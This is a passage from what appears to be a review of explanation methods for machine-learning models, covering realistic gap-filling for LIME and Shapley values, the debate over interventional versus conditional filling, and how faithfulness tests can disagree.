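| LIME, mean colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | 0.723 | 8.7–9.2 |
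| LILI | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | 0.852 | 12.1–12.6 |

### Why flat colour looked more realistic than DeepFill

The Fréchet distance compares two collections of pictures by means of 2,048 features that Inception v3 computes for each picture. Its formula is

‖μ − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ + Σ_g − 2(ΣΣ_g)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features over 10,000 real photographs, and μ_g and Σ_g are the same quantities for 50,000 altered pictures, five from each photograph.

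DeepFill's stray feathers and beaks help explain why it scored worse than flat colour. But the comparison also unfairly favours plain LIME. The altered pictures are made from the same photographs as the reference set, so untouched copies would score about zero, and plain LIME's mean-colour filling leaves a picture fairly close to its original.

The same caution applies to LILI's excellent score. The Fréchet distance measures how realistic the pictures are, so a filler can score well without removing anything. If LaMa had redrawn every rose hip perfectly, the distance would have been even lower, but the explanations would have been useless.

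The saliency score tests the explanation itself. It uses the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted patches, enlarges that crop to full size, and runs the classifier on it. The score is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log f(crop),

where a is the rectangle's share of the picture. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low score. The gap between LILI at its best and plain LIME is 0.19, which for crops of equal size means a probability about 21% higher. That is a modest gain from 100 photographs, since scores within the middle half of the photographs differed by more than 1.0 for every method.

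LILI scored best when patches were enlarged by three pixels. Enlarging them by eight pixels gave its worst score, slightly worse than no enlargement, even though this had erased objects well in the examples. An enlarged patch covers part of its neighbours, so some of their effect is credited to it.

### Why LILI was less stable than plain LIME

To measure rank agreement, Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times, with the same patches but new random vectors each time. They used an enlargement of five pixels for both inpainting methods. Their measure, Kendall's W, is 1 if every run ranks the top ten patches identically and 0 if the rankings don't agree at all.

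They suggest two causes for LILI's lower agreement. Plain LIME always fills a given patch with the same colour, whereas what LaMa fills in depends on which other patches are missing. Enlarged patches also overlap, so switching one off affects its neighbours.

A simple example shows how the first cause could work. Suppose an object lies across two patches and LaMa redraws it whenever either half remains. The classifier outputs 1 for three of the four possible presence vectors, and 0 only when both halves are gone. A linear surrogate fitted equally to all four gives each half a coefficient of 0.5, but its R² is only 0.67, because the effect of removing one half depends on whether the other remains. When a surrogate fits this badly, its coefficients depend more on which vectors are sampled.

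Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite: LIME-G was more consistent than LIME across batches of 500 altered pictures. But they compared it with grey patches, while Lindl and colleagues used mean colour as the baseline. Grey can push almost every output to zero, as with the kuvasz, and the ranking is then mostly noise. Mean colour leaves the picture recognisable, so the rankings are stable whether or not they are right. The two studies also used different classifiers and measures of agreement, but the choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement.

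### Diffusion models and cheaper distortions

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, fill gaps more convincingly than LaMa. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used one, Stable Diffusion, to test a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined the seals with the Segment Anything Model and replaced them with ice or water. They then compared the detector's output before and after each edit, without fitting a surrogate.

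In 36 of 44 photographs (82%), the detector no longer found any seals after the edit. Generating new backgrounds around the seals made detections disappear in only 6.4% of 660 pictures. These results suggest that the detector responds mainly to the seals rather than to the ice.

Replacing seals with boats worked less well. Stable Diffusion produced a plausible boat in 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector labelled half of those boats as seals. In one case, the detector made no detection in one edit but detected a seal with 45% confidence in another that looked similar. An explanation based on a single filling could therefore depend on the random seed.

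Generating the pictures is also slow. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a 2022 paper's rate of 50,000 pictures in five days on one graphics processor, or about nine seconds each. At that rate, the thousand pictures behind one LIME explanation would take 2.4 hours, compared with about 12 seconds for LILI. They expect newer diffusion models to be far faster, but still recommend the method for investigating particular failures rather than for routine use.

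In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) distort the "removed" patches instead of generating new content for them. They use noise, blur and contrast changes, which all occur in ordinary photographs. They also replace the cosine distance in LIME's weights with MS-SSIM, a measure designed to match how different two pictures look to people.

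They first tested the idea on two-dimensional points, where the true distribution is known. The more the sampled points resembled the real data, the closer the surrogate came to one fitted to real data. They concede that this may seem trivial. For photographs, they compared explanations of a clean picture with explanations of a noisy, blurred or low-contrast copy. The two explanations were always closer on average with MS-SSIM than with cosine distance. Distorting the patches in the same way as the picture helped with cosine distance, but the advantage did not hold with MS-SSIM.

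These distortions take almost no computation, but they remove little information. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the classifier's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32 after they blurred entire photographs. Similar explanations for clean and distorted copies are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would give identical explanations for both.

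### Filling gaps in sentences

Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and a classifier may react to the bad grammar instead of the missing word. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) imagine a classifier that labels all ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word would flip the label, so almost every word would seem important. Deleting words from a review already labeled negative would not change the label, so no word would seem important.

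They replace the word using BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from their context. For word i, the score is

f(x) − Σ p(w | rest of the sentence) · f(sentence with w in place of word i),

where the sum runs over possible words w. They approximate it by drawing 100 replacements. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, published the same idea six months later, with log odds in place of probabilities. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so they skip words with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the rest.

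Kim and colleagues give the example of the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as 97.9% likely to be positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank padding symbol lowers this to 89.0%, which makes the comma look important. They instead try words that BERT predicts could stand there and average the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities. The classifier's rating is 97.7% with "a" and 45.7% with "not", but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by just 0.1 percentage points. The comma's importance score is therefore close to zero. Across 500 reviews, the average score of neutral words fell from 0.175 with padding to 0.053 with BERT's replacements.

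A replacement word also adds its own meaning. Harbecke and Alt explain a classifier's negative verdict on the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". When BERT replaced "forced" with "cold", the verdict stayed negative. When it used "warm" or "beautiful", the classifier switched almost completely to positive, although "thoroughly condescending" was still there. This reveals a weakness in the classifier. But the high score for "forced" combines the effects of removing a negative word and adding a positive one, and the score alone doesn't separate them.

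Deletion and replacement produce different explanations. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, where deletions are especially disruptive. These correlations do not show which explanations are better. Harbecke and Alt consider their replacement method an improvement because it has a firmer theoretical basis, but they note that no general test of explanation methods exists and that a language model can write grammatical sentences that make no sense for the task.

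### Words that the language model can guess

The formula from the rose hip example also applies to words. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff," BERT restores a hidden "hot" with probability p = 0.9997, so 1 − p is 0.0003. Even if replacing "hot" with any other word lowered the classifier's output from 1 to 0, the score for "hot" would be 0.0003.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, confirmed that such scores depend little on the classifier. They randomised its final layer three times, and the scores for "hot" and "air" stayed near zero each time. The problem affects many words, since BERT guessed the hidden word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the data set. Excluding the original word from the candidates would not help when every other candidate is implausible.

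Pham and colleagues also questioned the evidence that replacement gives better explanations. They found that replacement and deletion each beat the other on the test that altered sentences the same way the method did. Kim and colleagues had tested their replacement method by replacing the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, and it beat padding. When Pham and colleagues repeated that test, replacement also beat plain deletion, scoring 0.492 against 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted the top-ranked words instead, deletion scored 0.424 and replacement scored 0.473.

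LIME can benefit more from language models than one-word methods can, because it deletes about half the words at once. On film reviews, this lowered a classifier's accuracy by 16 percentage points, while deleting a single word lowered it by 3.5. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill each of LIME's gaps with the word it rated most likely. To compare this version with ordinary LIME, they removed the words each ranked highest from the training data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell slightly but consistently more with the BERT version's words, so that version had found somewhat more informative words. BERT probably restores fewer of the original words when half the context is missing, which would make predictable words less of a problem than in the one-word methods.

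The filled version's explanations did not match human judgement any better than plain LIME's. Their overlap with the words people had marked as important was 0.317, compared with 0.319 for plain LIME.

### Sampling rows that could exist

LIME's default for tables draws each column separately, so it can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) keeps columns as the units of explanation but draws whole rows from an estimate of the data's distribution. Its simplest generator picks a real row close to the one being explained and adds a little random noise. This works poorly with many columns, so a second version first compresses the table with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the rows vary most. A third uses a variational autoencoder.

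In one test, a neural network predicts how far along a spiral a point lies from its two coordinates. At the point (0, 8), the first coordinate changes nearly eight times as fast as the second along the spiral, so it should get most of the credit. LIME gave most of the credit to the second coordinate, because many of its sampled points fell between the arms of the spiral, where the network had no training data. MeLIME sampled along the arm and credited the first coordinate, with the correct sign. The next section discusses whether an explanation should ignore what the network does between the arms.

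For a single flower from a dataset of iris flowers, the surrogate's predictions differed from the black-box model's by about 0.12 with LIME and by at most 0.04 with MeLIME. Each surrogate was compared with the model on its own neighbourhood, and a tighter neighbourhood is easier to fit, so part of the difference may be unrelated to how realistic the samples are.

MeLIME also sets the number of rows to draw automatically. It adds rows in batches and refits the surrogate until both the coefficients and the fitting error settle. This removes an arbitrary setting and some of the randomness, but it doesn't protect against a poor generator, since the coefficients can also settle on the wrong values.

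For text, MeLIME swaps one word at a time for another with a similar word embedding, ignoring the rest of the sentence. This produces phrases such as "elegant technology for wonderful masses". The odd phrasing did no harm in the test because the film-review classifier only counts words, but it could distort the predictions of a model that uses context.

Other generators suit tables that mix numbers and categories. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) uses CTGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce rows that another cannot tell from real ones. The black-box model labels the generated rows, and the surrogate is a decision tree with a linear equation in each leaf. CTGAN generates whole rows near the one being explained, so it doesn't estimate a missing income from a person's age and occupation.

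Diffusion models can fill individual cells. *DiffImpute* (2024) trains one on complete rows. To fill a gap, it starts the missing cells as noise and refines them step by step. At each step it also supplies the known cells, with a matching amount of noise added. The filled cells can become inconsistent with the known ones, so the method needs an extra procedure to reconcile them. *MissDDIM* (2025) avoids this mismatch by training directly on filling gaps. It hides some known cells at random and learns to predict them from the others. It also removes the randomness from the refinement steps, which makes filling faster and more repeatable.

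Both were designed to repair incomplete data, and neither was tested on explanations. Repeatability is useful for repairing a table, but v(S) is an average over different possible values. If a person's income could plausibly be 20,000 or 80,000, filling in a single value doesn't show how much the model's output depends on the income, even if the method gives the same value every time. Lindl and colleagues do cite one direct application, by Tritscher and colleagues in 2024, who used a diffusion model to replace removed columns when explaining detectors of unusual records. The quality of the explanations was stable across data sets and detectors.

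### Estimating the average without generating anything

For tables, there is a way to obtain v(S) without any fillings. The average of a quantity is also the number that minimises the squared error in predicting it, so

v(S) = the value of c that minimises E[(f(x) − c)² | x_S].

One can therefore run the black-box model only on real rows and train a second model to predict its outputs from the kept columns alone.

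The difficulty has been that each subset of columns needs its own trained model. Eight columns require 254 models, excluding the empty and full sets, and 20 columns require more than a million. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a table as input and predicts new rows in a single pass, so it doesn't need retraining for each subset.

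They tested it on artificial data with eight columns and known Shapley values. Generative samplers, including a variational autoencoder, did better than TabPFN when the columns were unrelated. TabPFN was close to them at a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring columns and ahead at 0.5 and 0.9. Methods that assumed a bell-shaped distribution did best, but the data came from that distribution. Across their artificial and real data, TabPFN was usually the most accurate method. Tree-based methods were slightly more accurate when the black-box model's output changed in jumps, but took much longer.

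The saving is limited because TabPFN still has to make a separate pass for each subset, so Olsen and Christensen kept to tables with few columns. The method also needs a set of real rows similar to the model's training data, and it returns only averages. A reader can check a sampler's altered rows for impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, but errors in TabPFN's averages can't be spotted this way.

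## Should perturbed inputs stay on the data manifold?

Conditional filling, rewriting and decoding from latent codes all aim to keep altered inputs on the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. Some researchers think this is the wrong aim. They want to know how the model responds to each input, and argue that realistic filling mixes information about that response with facts about the data.

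Most of the debate concerns Shapley values for tabular data, where impossible combinations of features are easy to spot. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". Whether perturbed inputs stay on the manifold also matters for LIME because, as Poyiadzi and colleagues point out, the sampled neighbourhood determines what a surrogate's explanation means.

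The two sides disagree about what should replace the removed part x_R. Conditional filling draws it from p(x_R | x_S), as in the previous section. Interventional filling, also called marginal filling, draws it from the data without regard to the part that stays:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

A grey patch is a simpler case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as interventional filling with a single fixed replacement.

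### A model that ignores one of its inputs

Suppose a lender's model receives two facts about each applicant: x₁ is 1 if the applicant owns a home, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant is married. The model returns x₁, so it approves every homeowner and ignores marriage. Half of the applicants own a home, half are married, and the two facts agree for 90% of applicants, so 45% are married homeowners, 45% are unmarried and don't own a home, 5% are unmarried homeowners, and 5% are married but don't own a home.

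To explain the approval of a married homeowner, (1, 1), the explainer needs the model's average output for each of the four presence vectors:

| Features kept | Interventional filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional and conditional filling differ only in the third row, where the applicant is known to be married and home ownership has to be filled in. Interventional filling draws from all applicants, half of whom own a home, while conditional filling draws from married applicants, 90% of whom do.

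With two features, a Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Interventional filling gives

x₁: [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] / 2 = 0.5

x₂: [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0,

and conditional filling gives

x₁: [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] / 2 = 0.3

x₂: [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.2.

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. But conditional filling gives two-fifths of the credit to a feature the model never uses.

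A linear surrogate has the same problem. If all four presence vectors have equal weight, each coefficient is the average output with the feature kept minus the average output with it removed. For interventional filling,

x₁: (1 + 1)/2 − (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5

x₂: (0.5 + 1)/2 − (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0,

and for conditional filling,

x₁: (1 + 1)/2 − (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.3

x₂: (0.9 + 1)/2 − (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.2.

The numbers match the Shapley values because both methods average the same two differences. With three or more features, the methods weight the differences differently and can disagree. The surrogate's R² is 1 with interventional filling but only 0.76 with conditional filling, even though the model is linear. With conditional filling, once you know that someone owns a home, learning that they are married adds nothing, and a sum of separate effects can't express that.

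### What models do with unfamiliar inputs

The main argument for realistic inputs is that a model isn't trained to behave sensibly on any others. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a network trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. The explainer removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder that never appears in the training data. The network's output for the placeholder depends largely on its random starting weights and the developer's settings. Every explanation compares the output for a word with the output for the placeholder, so a different random seed could change them all.

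Hase and colleagues object to strange inputs because readers expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, and would be surprised to learn that it also depends on the random seed. They don't think it is enough to complain that such inputs confuse the model. For a model that already exists, they say, confidence undoubtedly fell because somebody replaced part of the input.

Their remedy is to train the model on altered inputs as well, by adding to each batch a copy of every text with random words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets, but raised accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points. It is a good solution for a developer, but someone explaining another company's black-box model can't retrain it.

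Their results also complicate the case for generative filling. With ordinary models, filling gaps with a language model's suggestions often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best simple replacement. New words that changed the meaning may explain part of that drop. But BERT's training to predict hidden words included placeholders, so a text full of them may be less unusual for BERT than it looks to a person. A realistic appearance is only a rough guide to whether a model has learned to handle an input, which is what matters if the concern is the model's behavior.

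A different argument, from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020), is that two models can agree on every realistic input and still receive different explanations. Suppose home ownership and marriage always coincided. A model that returns x₁, one that returns x₂ and one that returns x₁ · x₂ would then make the same decision for every real applicant. For a married homeowner, interventional filling gives the three models credits of (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). These differences come entirely from how the models treat combinations of features that no real applicant has. Conditional filling gives (0.25, 0.25) for all three.

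Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts income from census records. They made a second version that gave the same prediction for 98.5% of people but responded less to the entry for sex. With interventional filling, the average credit for sex across the data fell to zero in the second version. With conditional filling, the two versions received similar explanations. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that an adversary can also deliberately hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes.

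They also built a test with a known right answer, using 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features copy the opposite value. An isolation forest, a method for finding unusual points, separated the two groups perfectly. The first five features make these points unusual, so they should receive the five largest credits. Interventional filling got this wrong for about a quarter of the unusual points at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional filling made far fewer mistakes.

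This is good evidence against interventional filling for detecting unusual records, but it doesn't show that the model is making errors. About half of the fillings combine features from a point with hidden value 0 and a point with hidden value 1. These combinations are unusual, so the forest is right to flag them. But the explainer is then comparing an unusual point with many other unusual points, which obscures what was unusual about it.

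### Why an ignored feature should get no credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional filling measures the wrong quantity. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Marriage and home ownership may affect each other or share a cause, but their entries in the model are separate causes of the output, and anyone can change one without changing the other. To find the effect of an entry, the explainer should therefore set it directly and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as interventional filling does.

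Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with the same model as the lender's, but with two features that always agree. Conditional filling then gives the ignored feature a credit of 1/4, the same as the feature the model uses. They consider this a serious failure because Shapley values are supposed to give no credit to an input that has no effect.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, found these hard to compute, and used interventional filling as an approximation in Kernel SHAP. Janzing and colleagues think interventional filling is the right choice, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional averages make the explanations worse.

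Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They compared both kinds of filling on linear models, where they defined a feature's correct credit as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the feature's average. Interventional filling came closer to this, but for a linear model that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so a supporter of conditional filling would not accept it as the correct answer.

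Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe a problem with estimating them by averaging the rows that match the kept values. In a table of precise measurements, the only matching row is often the one being explained. Keeping even one feature then gives the full output f(x), so every feature receives the same credit whatever the model does.

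To get around this, Frye and colleagues tried a variational autoencoder that generates the missing values and a network that predicts the average output directly, as TabPFN does. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.026 for the autoencoder, 0.012 for direct prediction and 0.045 for interventional filling. Yeh and colleagues prove that direct prediction can give the same useless answer as matching rows if the network is flexible enough to memorise its training data. The errors Frye and colleagues measured on new data suggest that this didn't happen in their tests, but it is a risk with small tables.

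### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional filling is true to the model, that conditional filling is true to the data, and that neither is right in general.

Their example of the first is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model to predict loan defaults on LendingClub, a lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

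That test changes one entry at a time and leaves the rest alone, so it favours interventional filling. A real applicant can't always do this, since paying off a credit card may also change their credit score and number of open accounts. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises Chen and colleagues on related grounds, arguing that being "true to the model" takes the model out of the setting where people use it and makes its effect on them harder to assess.

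The second example is a biologist who uses a model only to learn which genes determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one feature from a correlated group. Conditional filling found more of the 40 genes because it spread the credit across each group. They got a similar benefit from interventional filling by switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads the credit itself. That took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

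Conditional filling can even give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, conditional filling gave it a share of the credit. This would mislead a developer debugging the model, but it could help a regulator, because a model that doesn't receive race may still track it through other features. The lender's model never receives marital status, but it approves 90% of married applicants and 10% of unmarried ones, and the credit of 0.2 for marriage reflects that difference.

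### Discarding the impossible fillings

Two of Janzing's co-authors later helped to develop a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep interventional filling but throw away any filled-in row that falls outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

The explainer fixes the kept features, draws the others without regard to them, uses a separate classifier to check whether each result falls in Z, the set of realistic inputs, and averages the model's outputs over those that do. Z might contain every input above some level of probability density, or the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data. Changes to the model outside Z can't affect the explanation. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among all filling distributions with this property, theirs is the closest to the interventional distribution.

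The result depends heavily on where Z ends. If the lender's Z includes all four combinations, the credits are 0.5 and 0, as with interventional filling. Suppose instead that Z leaves out any combination with a probability below 10%. When the explainer keeps only "married", the one filling that survives is "owns a home", so v rises from 0.5 to 1. The credits become

x₁: [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.25

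x₂: [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.25.

The ignored feature now gets more credit than it did under conditional filling. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter Z makes the values less accurate measures of cause and effect, especially when realistic inputs fill only a small part of the space.

Their own, milder example uses 500 points with two features correlated at 0.85 and a model that returns the first feature. The restricted method ranked the second, ignored feature above the first for 4% of the points. Conditional filling did so for more than 30%, and interventional filling never did. They then made the model depend on the second feature as well, but only outside the manifold. Interventional filling ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the points, and the restricted method did so for about 10%.

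Taufiq and colleagues also tested classifiers that relied entirely on race for realistic inputs and on irrelevant columns for everything else. One set of inputs came from 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The restricted method ranked race first for most people and never ranked an irrelevant column first. Interventional and conditional filling both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. However, they used the same Z to build the deceptive classifiers and to explain them. An auditor would have to guess where the deception begins, and a poor guess would let some of it affect the explanations.

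### Weighting outputs by how common the input is

Yeh and colleagues keep the strange inputs but make them count for less. Their joint-baseline value fills the removed features from a fixed reference input x′ and multiplies the model's output by the probability density p of the result:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) · p(x_S, x′_R).

They derive this formula from a list of requirements and prove that no other formula meets all of them. For example, a feature that affects neither the model nor the density should add nothing, and changing the model on rare inputs should change v very little.

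Conditional filling fails the requirement about rare inputs because it divides by the probability of the kept values. Suppose 0.2% of applicants share a kept value, and half of them have the same unusual combination of values. That combination makes up 0.1% of the data but gets half the weight in the average. Frye and colleagues describe conditional values as immune to changes in the model off the manifold, which is true for models that agree on every possible input. Yeh and colleagues, however, consider changes in the model on inputs that are rare but possible.

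They tested this on census data by adding a bias on sex to an income model and reversing it for unrealistic records only. Over 99% of the predictions for real test records stayed the same. The credit for sex fell by more than half with conditional filling and turned negative with interventional filling, but barely changed with the joint-baseline value. For one of the two conditional methods, though, they used a different kind of attack, which altered the network that estimates the averages and not the income model.

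The price of this stability is that the credits no longer describe the model alone. For the lender's model with (0, 0) as the reference, v is 0 with neither feature kept, 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 with only x₁, 0 with only x₂ and 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 with both. The credits are

x₁: [(0.05 − 0) + (0.45 − 0)] / 2 = 0.25

x₂: [(0 − 0) + (0.45 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.20.

Marriage gets credit because it makes a homeowner more typical. Taufiq and colleagues give a more extreme case. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables and let the model return exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2), so the product of the density and the model's output depends only on x₂, and x₁, the only feature the model uses, gets no credit.

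### Which question each choice answers

| Choice | Credits for x₁ and x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 and 0 | How does the output respond if someone changes this entry alone? |
| Conditional | 0.3 and 0.2 | How much does knowing this feature tell us about the output? |
| Manifold-restricted, without rare combinations | 0.25 and 0.25 | How does the output respond to changes that stay inside a chosen region? |
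| Joint-baseline, from (0, 0) | 0.25 and 0.2 | How much does this feature add to the output multiplied by how common the input is? |

The first question is usually the right one for a debugger or a loan applicant, provided that the model behaves sensibly on odd combinations of features. In the spiral example from the previous section, a developer worried about faulty sensors needs to know what the network does between the arms. Someone who wants to know why an ordinary point got its prediction doesn't need that information, and MeLIME's neighbourhood suits them better. LIME-G and LILI tend to address the conditional question.

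Researchers still disagree about which choice is standard. In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen called conditional Shapley values standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) described the interventional view as dominant in recent work. The second description fits the software better. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used packages default to interventional filling.

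*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes the opposite side, arguing that people mostly want to understand a model on the data it was built for. It rejects rows that mix values from different people. Yet in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a method that draws each removed feature separately, which strays even further from the manifold than ordinary interventional filling. Sarpong and Commey don't favor either choice, but ask researchers to report which one they made.

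The choice doesn't matter if the features are independent, because both kinds of filling then draw from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest describing inputs by independent factors, much as a disentangled code would. The lender could record home ownership and whether it agrees with marriage. These two features are independent, and both kinds of filling give home ownership 0.5 and agreement 0. But marriage and agreement are also independent and describe the same applicants equally well. With that pair, both kinds of filling give marriage 0.45 and agreement 0.05. Every altered applicant is realistic under either description, but the second gives nearly all the credit to marriage, which the model ignores.

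## Do the reported gains in faithfulness hold up?

Some of the reported gains hold up, but most are less certain than the published scores suggest. Developers of a new representation usually choose the test, and different tests can give conflicting results even for the same picture and classifier. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analysed eight published measures of faithfulness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and sorted them into three families.

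### What the tests reward

Tests of correspondence check whether an explanation's numbers predict how the output changes. Infidelity, for example, is

E[(φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²],

where φ is the list of coefficients and I is a random alteration of the input. The R² of a LIME surrogate measures the same kind of match over a neighbourhood. A reconstruction test looks for it on unaltered inputs, by rebuilding the model's outputs from the explanation.

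Tests of dependence, such as deletion tests, remove the units that the explanation ranks highest and score the explanation higher when the output drops more. Tests of retained support, such as insertion tests, keep only the top units and score the explanation higher when the output stays high. Lindl and colleagues used a test of this second kind when they ran the classifier on a crop.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures from different families can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a classifier's output for "dog" is 0.8 if the dog's head or body is visible, plus 0.1 if grass is visible. The output is 0.9 for a picture that shows all three. In one explanation, the most important unit is the head, and in another it is the grass.

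| Unit named | Output with only that unit kept | Output with only that unit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The retained-support test and the deletion test both describe the classifier correctly, but they favour different features. The retained-support test favours the head, because the head alone is almost enough to support the prediction. The deletion test favours the grass, because the body makes up for a missing head.

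Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation claims, and that this should depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history, and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising one particular correspondence score. A lender that adopts the procedure has therefore chosen a measure of faithfulness, perhaps without realising it.

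### Why different units get incomparable scores

A surrogate's R² is 1 minus its mean squared error divided by the variance of the model's outputs. Two surrogates with the same error of 0.01 would have R² values of 0.5 and 0.9 if the output variance were 0.02 in one neighbourhood and 0.10 in the other. Removing a larger unit hides more of the input, which tends to increase the output variance, so larger units can raise R² without making the surrogate more accurate.

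Telnoff and colleagues' results on scanned documents may show this effect. They compared nine ways of dividing a page, with the same classifier and the same version of LIME. Using text boxes plus a single unit for everything outside them gave the highest R², 0.571, but also the worst deletion score, 0.359, where lower is better. Text boxes alone had a deletion score of 0.031. Blacking out all the blank paper at once probably changes the output so much that one coefficient accounts for much of the variation, whatever LIME learns about the text.

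Quickshift had the second-best deletion score, 0.073, even though its insertion score was the worst. Both curves stay low if scattered black patches make the classifier lose confidence wherever they fall on the page. A good deletion score can therefore reflect a fragile classifier rather than a good explanation.

Unit size distorts deletion tests too. Suppose a classifier's output is proportional to the visible area of the picture. If the picture is divided into ten equal patches, removing one patch lowers the output by 10%. If it is divided into ten objects, removing the largest, which fills 40% of the picture and so ranks first, lowers the output by 40%. The object-based explanation looks four times as faithful, although the classifier does not recognize objects. A fairer test would hide equal areas, or compare each explanation with a random ordering of its own units.

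A surrogate also has an advantage on the kind of input it learned from, as in the comparisons involving ABELE and UnCLE. A score on one data set may not carry over to another. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 tables. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on how complex the data were and how the features were distributed.

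### How the fill decides a deletion test

Even when the units are fixed, the method that wins a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted units. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods that assign an importance to each pixel, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50 classifier. The ranking changed considerably with the choice of replacement.

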